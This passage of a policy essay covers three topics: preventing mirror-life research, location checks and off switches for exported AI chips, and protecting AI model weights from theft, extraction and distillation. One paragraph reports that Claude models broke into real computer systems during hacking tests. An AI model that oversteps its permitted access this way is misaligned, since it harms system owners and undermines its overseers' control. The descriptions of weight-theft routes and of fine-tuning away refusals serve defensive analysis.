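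By early 2024, a growing group was asking experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. The immunologist Timothy Hand was unworried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind when he saw that earlier steps in the immune response, such as detecting the invader, depend on chirality. Glass remembers feeling ill when he realised where his work of the past 20 years might lead.

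The group briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments and several research funders. The paper then appeared on 12 December 2024 with a 299-page technical report.

### What the authors estimated and asked for

Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Two of the 38 authors gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* puts the cost at about half a billion dollars. In November 2026, Glickstein repeated the 10-to-30-year range in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, written for the RAND Corporation.

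The paper made these recommendations:

- Nobody should try to create a mirror organism, even one with built-in safety features, unless compelling evidence shows that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Funders should say that they won't support such work.
- Scientists and governments should also prevent the production of certain components that would bring a complete organism close, and should consider monitoring sales of some materials.
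- Research on mirror molecules for medicine should continue without new restrictions, as should much of the work on building ordinary cells from scratch.

The authors didn't trust containment, because accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories and somebody could remove the safety features on purpose. In Think Global Health, the two authors wrote that once any mirror bacterium existed, removing its safeguards would take only moderate training in molecular biology. The half-billion-dollar estimate is therefore for the first mirror bacterium, and a dangerous successor might cost far less.

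### What happened in 2025 and 2026

After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement saying that no one should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester held meetings on the risks, and the National University of Singapore planned another for autumn 2026. Several of the paper's authors helped found a nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to organise this work.

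Funders could act easily by announcing what they would not fund. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation ruled out funding research leading to a mirror microorganism, and Renaissance Philanthropy published a similar statement in November 2025. Britain's main public research funder did less, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

International bodies also took up the warning. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In February 2026, the WHO saw few foreseeable benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. A month later, *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for a global forum to set "red lines" well before anyone could build a mirror organism.

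These were recommendations, and in February 2026 Ireland saw no sign of a moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was disappointed, because he thought a promise not to pursue mirror life directly was "a simple ask". The paper's authors did not believe that anyone was still pursuing it. A voluntary norm can stop a project when the few groups interested in it all know one another, but it doesn't protect against a laboratory that works in secret.

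### Is the danger real?

Ornes quotes two doubters. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, thinks mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Andy Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin ranks them at "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he wants more study. In Cara (2026), *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, the materials scientist Richard Robinson says nobody knows whether such organisms would survive outside controlled conditions.

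Another objection is that some sugars on the surfaces of cells, including disease-causing microbes, already occur in both left-handed and right-handed forms, and immune systems can recognise both. Michael Kay, a biochemist who co-wrote the warning, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was not enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk. Asimov Press notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report.

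Experiments could narrow this disagreement without anyone building a mirror organism. Fady's centre has run computer simulations which suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, and it has drawn up a list of laboratory tests. Most importantly, researchers can use mirror molecules, which can't reproduce, to investigate whether immune systems would detect the bacteria. If the tests showed a strong immune response, the case for a ban would be much weaker.

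Few people support creating mirror organisms, even among those who see uses for mirror molecules. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) applied a framework they had developed for risky experiments on infectious agents. They concluded that the molecules were worth pursuing but the risks of the organisms far outweighed the benefits.

The harder dispute is over the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins, and a mirror version might produce mirror medicines more efficiently than chemists can. Adamala and others would stop there, because they think getting from a mirror ribosome to a mirror organism would be fairly easy. Zhu sees a large gap between a mirror ribosome and a living cell, and warns against restricting early research that could help patients. A US National Academies publication includes points on both sides,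 among them that a mirror ribosome might be a red line and that it is premature to identify measures for reducing the risk.

### Why stopping was cheap

Nobody depended on mirror organisms, because nobody had built one. Researchers gave up a cherished goal and some grant applications, but no company lost a product and no patient lost a treatment. Think Global Health contrasts this with chlorofluorocarbons, which had already made a hole in the ozone layer and were in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world by the time policymakers acted. The dispute over the mirror ribosome shows that people already give up more by stopping work on a technology with a plausible medical use, and they would give up even more if a company were selling medicines made that way.

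Early prevention is cheap because of its timing, regardless of how hard the harmful thing is to build. Creating mirror life for half a billion dollars over 10 to 30 years would cost $17 million to $50 million a year. Bostrom's measure of "moderately easy" would come to half a million dollars, a thousandth of that total, if five people were each paid $100,000 for a year. No small actor could pay for mirror life today, and money alone would not supply the missing science. The low cost of protection therefore did not imply that causing harm was cheap.

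A weaker version of the symmetry argument does fit this case. If refusing a $4 million grant can slow the field down, awarding one can speed it up. But $4 million is less than 1 per cent of the estimated cost of a mirror bacterium, so awarding it would bring a possible catastrophe only slightly closer.

The warning rested partly on a belief that mirror life would become cheaper to make. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board thinks that continued progress could make it cheaper and simpler, so that a wider range of people might try. If the cost halved every two years, half a billion dollars would fall to about half a million in 20 years, which a small actor could afford. Nobody knows the real rate. Much of the progress would come from legitimate research, so the warning protects people partly by discouraging research that would make mirror life cheaper. Adamala and colleagues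 wanted anyone who attempted it to face several difficult, costly and slow steps.

Even if the price never fell, the warning could still prevent an accident, because a rich company or a government laboratory with good intentions could afford half a billion dollars. Glass said in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that he could imagine a drug company promising to build completely safe mirror life and asking the public to trust its containment.

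How much the paper and meetings achieved depends on who is right about the science. If mirror organisms are impossible or would die out in the wild, the warning removed no risk, and the first premise of the symmetry argument fails. If the warning is correct, the paper and meetings may have prevented a very large loss for the cost of some salaries and travel.

### Why the authors went public

A public warning can give attackers ideas, and this one described a possible threat to most life on Earth. Two people who helped write it acknowledge in Think Global Health that an extremist group seeking to cause as much harm as possible might pursue mirror bacteria. They also point out that the Soviet Union and apartheid South Africa ran secret biological weapons programmes.

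The main reason for speaking out, which Noema takes from the technical report, was that well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life eventually if nobody raised serious concerns. A private message to a few laboratories would not have reached everyone whose work contributed. Chemists who made mirror molecules didn't know how far biologists had got with artificial cells, and biologists didn't know how large the chemists' molecules had become. Students and funders who entered the field later would also have missed it. With a software flaw, by contrast, researchers can tell one maintainer in private and wait for a patch.

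Secrecy would also have hidden less than it seems, because *Science* had printed the Purdue chemists' warning in 1992 and a 2010 article in *Wired* had described how a mirror microbe might destroy life as we know it. Publishing the full analysis also let outsiders look for mistakes, as the authors had asked. Zhu, Ellington and others challenged it, which they could hardly have done if it had been a confidential briefing.

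The case against publication is strongest for the technical report, because it assesses feasibility as well as danger. Church told *Harvard Magazine* that "somebody who is sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work. His remark is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 10 to 30 years, but if Church is even partly right, a document that collects scattered findings and explains why they matter could save such a person time. The researchers could have published a short warning and given the details only to vetted readers, as Microsoft's team later did with its work on DNA screening. But a claim this alarming needs scrutiny, and critics would then have had less evidence to examine.

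The long wait makes publication safer, because nobody who read the report in 2024 could act on it soon. But the report will still be available when the technology is cheaper, and somebody could use it then. Publication makes most sense if scientists and governments use the years before then to test the claims and keep mirror life difficult to make. Some of that work has begun. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (2026), for example, proposes a way to detect mirror organisms in case prevention fails.

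## Location checks and off switches in AI chips

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's best ones with machines from the Dutch company ASML. Compute governance means using control over chips to influence who can build and run powerful AI. A rule that binds a few chip companies affects AI developers all over the world, whereas a norm against mirror life has to be accepted by every laboratory that might attempt it.

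The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022, and the shortage there is large enough to make smuggling very profitable. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a campaign page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, puts the United States' share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. It adds that the Chinese company Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, while annual Chinese demand for a single Nvidia model was an estimated 1.8 million.

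American lawmakers want to know where exported chips end up, and some people also want a built-in way to switch off stolen ones. Such a switch would be a reversible control, because someone who stole access to it could use it to do harm.

### The evidence of smuggling

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024, and more than $1 billion worth in three months of 2025. The group is campaigning for location checks, so it has a reason to choose high figures, but criminal cases also involve large sums. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to the news story *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

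Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier said there was "no evidence" of diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (NPR, 2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) adds that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore that the Justice Department is also investigating. Huang's testimony leaves little doubt that smuggling happens, but its scale is still uncertain.

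### How to tell where a chip is

A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that identifies it. The server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and each exchange covers the distance twice, so a chip that replies after *t* milliseconds is at most about

*d* = 200 × *t* / 2 = 100*t*

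kilometres away. A reply within 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 kilometres of the server. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a server in Singapore in less than about 45 milliseconds. Replies to several servers narrow down the location. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because a busy network causes delays as well as distance.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of this method at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* gives about 50 miles. Either is accurate enough to tell Singapore from mainland China, but not one data centre from its neighbour. Voltgrid News also reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere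 it isn't.

Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip, so it wouldn't catch remote use from another country. When he opened the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, described reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

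A remote off switch would let someone disable a chip from a distance. The chip might shut down on command, or it might need regular permission to run and stop when that permission expired. A location check only provides information. If a smuggled chip fails the check, it keeps running, and the seller can do little except refuse the buyer's next order and call the authorities. An off switch would protect more because it would make the smuggled chip useless, but it would also be far more dangerous if the wrong people controlled it.

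### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill would have required location checks on exported advanced chips within 180 days. It would also have ordered a study of further measures, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and the Commerce Department would have had to require any measure it judged appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* concluded that manufacturers would in effect be installing a kill switch. That was an exaggeration, because the bill itself required only a study of such measures, though the study could have led to a requirement.

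In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a milder version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It leaves out the phrase about modifying chips and gives the Commerce Department a year to make rules, after assessing what would work. Companies could satisfy the rules with on-site inspections or, in some cases, declarations by an American company that controls the chips. The amendment specifies that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch or a location check that needs new hardware.

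The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says language of this kind explicitly forbids kill switches, which is also an exaggeration. The amendment doesn't tell the department to require them, but it still lets the department study any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and later make some of those methods compulsory. Congress could add a sentence explicitly ruling out off switches if it wants to.

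The bill has broad support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March, a week after a co-founder of the server company Super Micro was indicted over chips allegedly sent to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* lists the vote as 42 to 0. By July, senators planned to attach the bill and two related ones to the annual defence bill, according to a news item reposted by the Office of Senator Banks (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On the day Huang testified, Scott gave the last approval needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill.

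### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025, Nvidia launched software that checks where its chips are, stressing that it contained no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). The tool, called Fleet Intelligence, locates chips by combining data from the servers with signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. Bloomberg saw this as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026).

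The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than smugglers are thought to have taken to China in 2024 alone. Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts or what happens to companies that refuse. Voltgrid News adds that the tool relies on signed reports, which work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, so many older chips could still disappear unnoticed.

Companies have publicly disagreed about whether such checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's technical staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm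 this. Engineers have also demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's older H100 chips (Dorsey, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, 2026).

Little public information is available about cost. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is free and its code is open to inspection, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). A reseller interviewed for the article worried more about delays for honest customers than about cost. The estimate for 2024 implies a price of $36,000 to $50,000 per smuggled chip, so a check that cost $100 a chip would add less than 0.3 per cent. Inspections and investigations would cost extra.

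Under both versions of the bill, the Commerce Department would also have to estimate how much an attacker would need to spend to tamper with chips, disable them or get round the protections on a large scale. Publishing the estimate would provide direct evidence on whether the protections had created a cheap way to do harm, but it could also help an attacker. Both versions allow the department to keep part of its report classified.

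### Would an off switch be a gift to attackers?

In the summer of 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had hidden access points (Kicevski, *Nvidia Firmly Denies Any Secret Backdoors or Kill Switches in Its GPUs*, 2025). Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, soon denied that they did in a blog post (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). Reber argued in Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in off switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He wrote that one weak point could shut down a whole system, and that Nvidia's chips run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars.

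This is a strong argument against an off switch. Manufacturers would have to build the switch into every chip of a given model, including those nobody would ever steal. An attacker who gained control of it could disable huge numbers of chips without finding a separate flaw in each data centre. People would certainly try, since strangers attacked the web address holding back WannaCry within a day of its registration. Defenders can concentrate on protecting one switch, as they did with that address, but a single failure would affect everyone using the chips.

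Reber's examples are less convincing as an objection to the bill. The June amendment directs the Commerce Department to set requirements only for chips in AI data centres outside the United States, so it would not cover most hospital scanners. Allied countries would still have reason to worry, because their hospitals and banks increasingly depend on data centres that use the exported chips.

Supporters of location checks reply that they don't want anyone to have the power to disable chips. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the software would report only an approximate location, could not slow or stop the chip, and would stay under the owner's control. If so, an attacker who took over the system would learn only which region a chip was in. That would seldom matter for a commercial data centre whose address is public. It could matter for a secret military site, which could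 use inspections instead.

To show that Nvidia agrees, the group quotes Reber as writing that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but Reber wrote "optional software features". The omission weakens the group's reply because the bill would make location checks compulsory for exported chips, and Nvidia's new rule already does so for some customers. A dishonest owner can also easily defeat a check that they fully control, so officials who want reliable results will be tempted to take away some of that control. If smuggled chips keep running after failing the check, officials may ask for an off switch next.

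The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that location software might also contain flaws that let an attacker do more than read locations. Any software that runs close to the hardware, including the updates and monitoring tools Nvidia already supplies, could have such flaws. A location check therefore increases an existing risk somewhat, whereas an off switch would create a new power that attackers could steal.

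Nvidia has a commercial interest in this dispute. It earns money from a chip wherever the chip ends up, and in 2025 it needed to reassure both Chinese and American customers. Faisal reports that Nvidia told investors to expect no revenue from China but still made $2.4 billion there in its latest reported quarter from less advanced products. At the hearing, Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million on lobbying against his earlier chip bill. Nvidia's commercial interest is a good reason to distrust its claims about what is feasible, which outsiders can't easily check. It matters less for the argument about off switches, because anyone can follow the reasoning without trusting the company.

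The Chinese summons also suggests that suspicion of an off switch could do harm even if no switch exists. Buyers who suspect that a foreign government can turn off their chips have a reason to buy other chips, even inferior ones. If enough of them did, Nvidia would lose some of the dominance that makes compute governance possible.

### The Clipper chip

Both sides compare these proposals to the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency designed it to encrypt phone calls while letting officials listen in when the law allowed. The government planned to store a copy of each chip's unique key, and anyone who stole the copies could have listened too. Security experts and privacy advocates fiercely opposed the chip, and the government eventually abandoned it.

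The stored keys are a good analogy for an off switch, because in both cases a thief would gain the same power as the government, but they are a poor analogy for a location check. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that Clipper needed special hardware with a secret design and existed to read private messages, while software that measures signal delay doesn't need new hardware or access to what the chip is computing.

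But Clipper is weak evidence of how often such powers get stolen, because few people bought the chip and the keys were hardly worth stealing. Its best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze demonstrated in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The people the government most wanted to overhear would have had the best reason to exploit it. Smugglers have the same incentive to defeat a location check, so the check would most likely fail by not stopping them, which would waste money but give attackers no new way to do harm.

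### When a few companies supply everyone

Concentration also makes the supply of chips fragile. The MATCH Act, one of the bills now attached to the defence bill, would restrict what ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron can sell to China. It would also make companies such as ASML ask for American permission before servicing restricted machines there. Rules for a handful of companies could therefore limit chip production across China. Writing these rules takes lawmakers little effort, but they would be expensive for ASML, which expects about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China. Because chip production depends on so few companies, a war, an earthquake or sabotage that stopped one of them would affect nearly every AI developer, and competitors could not replace its output quickly.

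Published work on deliberate disruption is mostly about states. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a country making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the threat could discourage such a bid. The argument assumes that sabotaging an AI project is much easier than completing one. If that is right, sabotage is cheap compared with the project itself, but it can still be far beyond the means of anyone smaller than a major power.

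A small group might briefly interrupt the supply, but keeping it stopped would be much harder because the companies and several governments would spend heavily on repairs and protection. A short interruption would also do limited damage, since chips already in data centres would keep working. If production stopped for three months and then resumed at its old rate, the world's stock of AI chips would be about three months behind where it would otherwise have been.

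A stoppage lasting years would be far worse. Factories that make AI chips also make chips for phones, cars and medical equipment, so the economic damage could be enormous, though it would probably still fall well short of Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation. Taking over an off switch could do sudden harm to hospitals or other services that relied on AI, but most of the chips would presumably work again once somebody restored permission to run. A war between nuclear powers over the supply of chips could easily pass the threshold, but starting one would take decisions by governments as well as an attack on a factory.

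## Protecting the weights of AI models

Chip controls make it harder to train an advanced AI model, but anyone who copies a finished model can skip the training. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model, and the developer can't recall a copy once it gets out. Developers usually keep the weights of their best models on their own servers, where customers can send questions and receive answers without access to the weights.

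### What a thief gains

Developers try to prevent misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and by running separate software that reads questions and answers, blocks some of them and flags suspicious accounts. That software stays on the developer's servers, so a thief who copies the weights doesn't get it. The thief can then train the copy further until it stops refusing, and the developer will never see what anyone asks it. In May 2025, Anthropic gave this as its reason for guarding weights, warning that stolen weights could let people use its models "without deployment protections".

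Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), the report that most discussions of weight security start from, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The developers also needed huge amounts of data and methods that outsiders may not know. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process), or under $7 per million words.

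A thief would still need hardware to run the model. Holding a terabyte of weights in memory takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Those chips would cost roughly $470,000 to $650,000 at the prices implied by the smuggling estimates for 2024, and renting them for a short time would cost much less. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, but many employees know it and the thief may be able to work it out from the weights. A well-funded small actor could therefore afford to run a stolen model, and the main obstacle is stealing it.

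By 2024, RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cites leaks from Meta in 2023 and from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither leak caused a catastrophe, though both models were much weaker than today's.

### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal weights. The attacks range from guessing passwords to bribery, burglary and military takeover. Attackers have used the vast majority of them against real targets.

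RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defined a security level for each class. A company reaches a given level when it can probably stop attackers of that class:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. criminal groups, terrorists and disloyal employees
4. ordinary operations by states with strong hacking agencies
5. top-priority operations by the most capable states

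Small actors belong mostly in the first three classes. RAND judged that eight of the 38 kinds of attack were probably beyond all three classes but within reach of states. That leaves 30 that small actors might manage, but RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic security. It also counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if many steps remained. For example, RAND mentions a $180 cable that can give somebody full remote control of a device. The price of the cable is no guide to the cost of stealing a model, because the thief would still have to get from that device to the weights and copy them out.

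The experts agreed more about weaker attackers than about states, and they generally regarded employees as a serious risk. RAND thought its estimates for states might be too low, because many of the best operations never become public and a state that has already built its tools can reuse them for much less than they first cost.

Developers have good reason to keep the details of their defences private, so outsiders have to judge those defences mainly by their stated aims and by what goes wrong. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes security for Claude Opus 4 meant to stop non-state attackers. Anthropic did not claim that this security could stop states. It was close to RAND's third level, although Anthropic was still working on protection against sophisticated insiders.

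A year later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extended the five levels to technical know-how. RAND wrote that the measures at the lower levels match good practice that most leading developers "might already be implementing". This is a weak assurance, and it doesn't cover the higher levels.

Some of the failures in 2026 involved basic precautions. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models had internet access because of a mistake in setting up another company's test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security and partly to the models' own behaviour. The incidents did not involve stolen weights, but a barrier meant to contain the models had failed by accident.

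### Making the copy slow

In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls. Many were standard practice elsewhere, such as requiring two people to approve access. Another limits how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights. This limit is better suited to weights than to most other secrets, because weights are so large.

The time needed to copy a file is

*t* = *S* / *r*

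where *S* is the size of the file and *r* is the speed at which data can leave. A terabyte is a million megabytes. At 1 megabyte a second, copying it takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. At 1,000 megabytes a second it takes less than 17 minutes.

If the security team needs a day to notice the traffic and cut it off, the thief gets 86 gigabytes at the slower speed, which is less than 9 per cent of the weights and not enough to run the model. At the faster speed, the thief has the whole model before most teams could work out what the alert means.

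Such a limit can be cheap because sending answers to customers takes little bandwidth. A thousand-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes, so a terabyte could hold more than 160 million of them. At 1 megabyte a second, a service could send about 170,000 words a second. A large service sends more than that and would need a higher limit, but each answer is still tiny compared with the model that writes it. Anthropic has not published its limit or what it cost to set up.

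A limit on how fast data can be copied protects larger models better. At 1 megabyte a second, a 10-terabyte model would take 116 days to copy. A one-megabyte list of passwords would take one second, so the same limit does almost nothing to protect small secrets.

The announcement implied that, without the limit, an intruder who reached the weights could have copied them too quickly for anyone to react. Any other developer without such a limit had the same weakness. Anthropic added that setting up the limit had forced it to understand how data was leaving its systems, which suggests it had not fully understood this before.

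A weakness in the last barrier is usually strong evidence of a cheap way to cause harm, but it is weaker evidence here because most of the expense is in reaching that barrier. The announcement also didn't tell attackers how to get in. The limit on copying speed works the same way whatever route an intruder took, so it is more like a smoke alarm than a software patch. Switching it off would make copying fast again, but an attacker would still need access to the weights.

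The limit also depends on people responding to alarms. If nobody investigates for two weeks, a thief who needs 11.6 days to copy the weights will succeed. The limit can't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage device, and it may not cover a second copy kept somewhere less secure. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" in 2025. It expected to lower them over time until stealing the weights unnoticed became very difficult, even for an attacker who had taken over much of its network.

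### Copying without breaking in

An outsider can learn something about a model just by using it. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one layer from each of two OpenAI models for under $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer model, would cost less than $2,000. They told the affected companies and published after OpenAI and Google had introduced defences.

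In this case the repaired weakness had been cheap to exploit, so the symmetry argument is right about the cost of the attack. But exploiting the weakness revealed only a small part of each model, and nobody could run a model with that part alone, so the argument is wrong that the attack was a cheap way to cause a catastrophe.

Distillation is a more practical way to copy a model's abilities. Someone asks the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The imitation may be worse than the original, and making it requires a model to start from and chips to train it on. RAND included distillation among its 38 kinds of attack, but most of its experts were very unsure how feasible the AI-specific attacks were.

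In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models in this way. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with all three.

A limit on outgoing data would not have prevented this. At a thousand words each, 16 million answers would total about 100 gigabytes, and they would have gone out as ordinary replies to customers. A developer has to look for suspicious accounts and patterns of questions instead. Running 24,000 accounts is a lot of work for a small actor, although copying one narrow skill would presumably take fewer accounts.

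### The intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral revealed that its AI agents had got into some of Anthropic's business systems. Four former employees of the Department of Government Efficiency, a US cost-cutting office that has since closed, had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the test was part of a programme in which Anthropic lets outsiders look for and report flaws.

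According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents gained access within 12 hours through flaws in business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and internal messages about advanced models. Cathedral concluded that weaknesses in ordinary office software could endanger even the most advanced organisations, and said it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

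Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting. Anthropic also said that it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The systems held some business contacts and basic account records, but the intruders did not reach customers' conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done.

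Both companies have an interest in how people see the incident. Cathedral sells AI security tools to government agencies and businesses, so an alarming result is good advertising, while Anthropic needs customers to trust it. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Washington Post's request and thought the problem was serious. He said that managing the risk from outside software is difficult for every company, but that Anthropic could have done better.

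*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a US official whose reasoning resembles the symmetry argument. The official suggested that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do this, China might not be far behind. But the startup had $160 million from investors, and it had permission to attempt the hack, so its staff did not have to avoid arrest. They also reached salary records rather than a model.

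The intrusion is good evidence that office software can be a cheap way into a leading AI company, but weak evidence about how secure the weights are. Cathedral did not reach the weights, but it lost its access quickly and says it deliberately took little, so nobody outside the two companies can tell how far it could have gone.

The messages about advanced models may have been the most valuable thing within reach. RAND notes that technical know-how is spread across documents, conversations and people's memories, and that some of it can leak in a brief conversation or through a glimpse of a screen. In the same month, the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee accused of hiding a recording device in an executives' meeting room, a charge the employee denies. Know-how can help a rival company or a state train its own model, but it is much less useful to a small actor, who can't afford the training.

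### What a stolen model would add

Anyone can legally download a model that is only a few months behind the best ones on sale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on 3 December with an index that combines many tests. The best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, now leads with 368. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

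The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better downloadable model. Using a different index, Epoch AI found that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026.

Both figures may understate what a thief would gain. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The gap also varies by ability, and in hacking it was six to seven months in October.

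Stealing a model that is already on sale would therefore save a small actor who wants to do harm only months. That is a modest gain for such a difficult crime, since the same person could wait and download a comparable model. The months may matter more to a state in a close race with its rivals, and they also matter to defenders hurrying to repair software, as in Project Glasswing.

This reasoning assumes that companies will keep releasing strong models for anyone to download. If they stopped, a stolen model would stay ahead of the downloadable ones for longer, so guarding weights would protect people for longer.

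It also applies only to models already on sale. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Someone who had stolen the weights of Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, in April 2026 would have had its hacking abilities without Anthropic's monitoring, while most defenders could not use the model.

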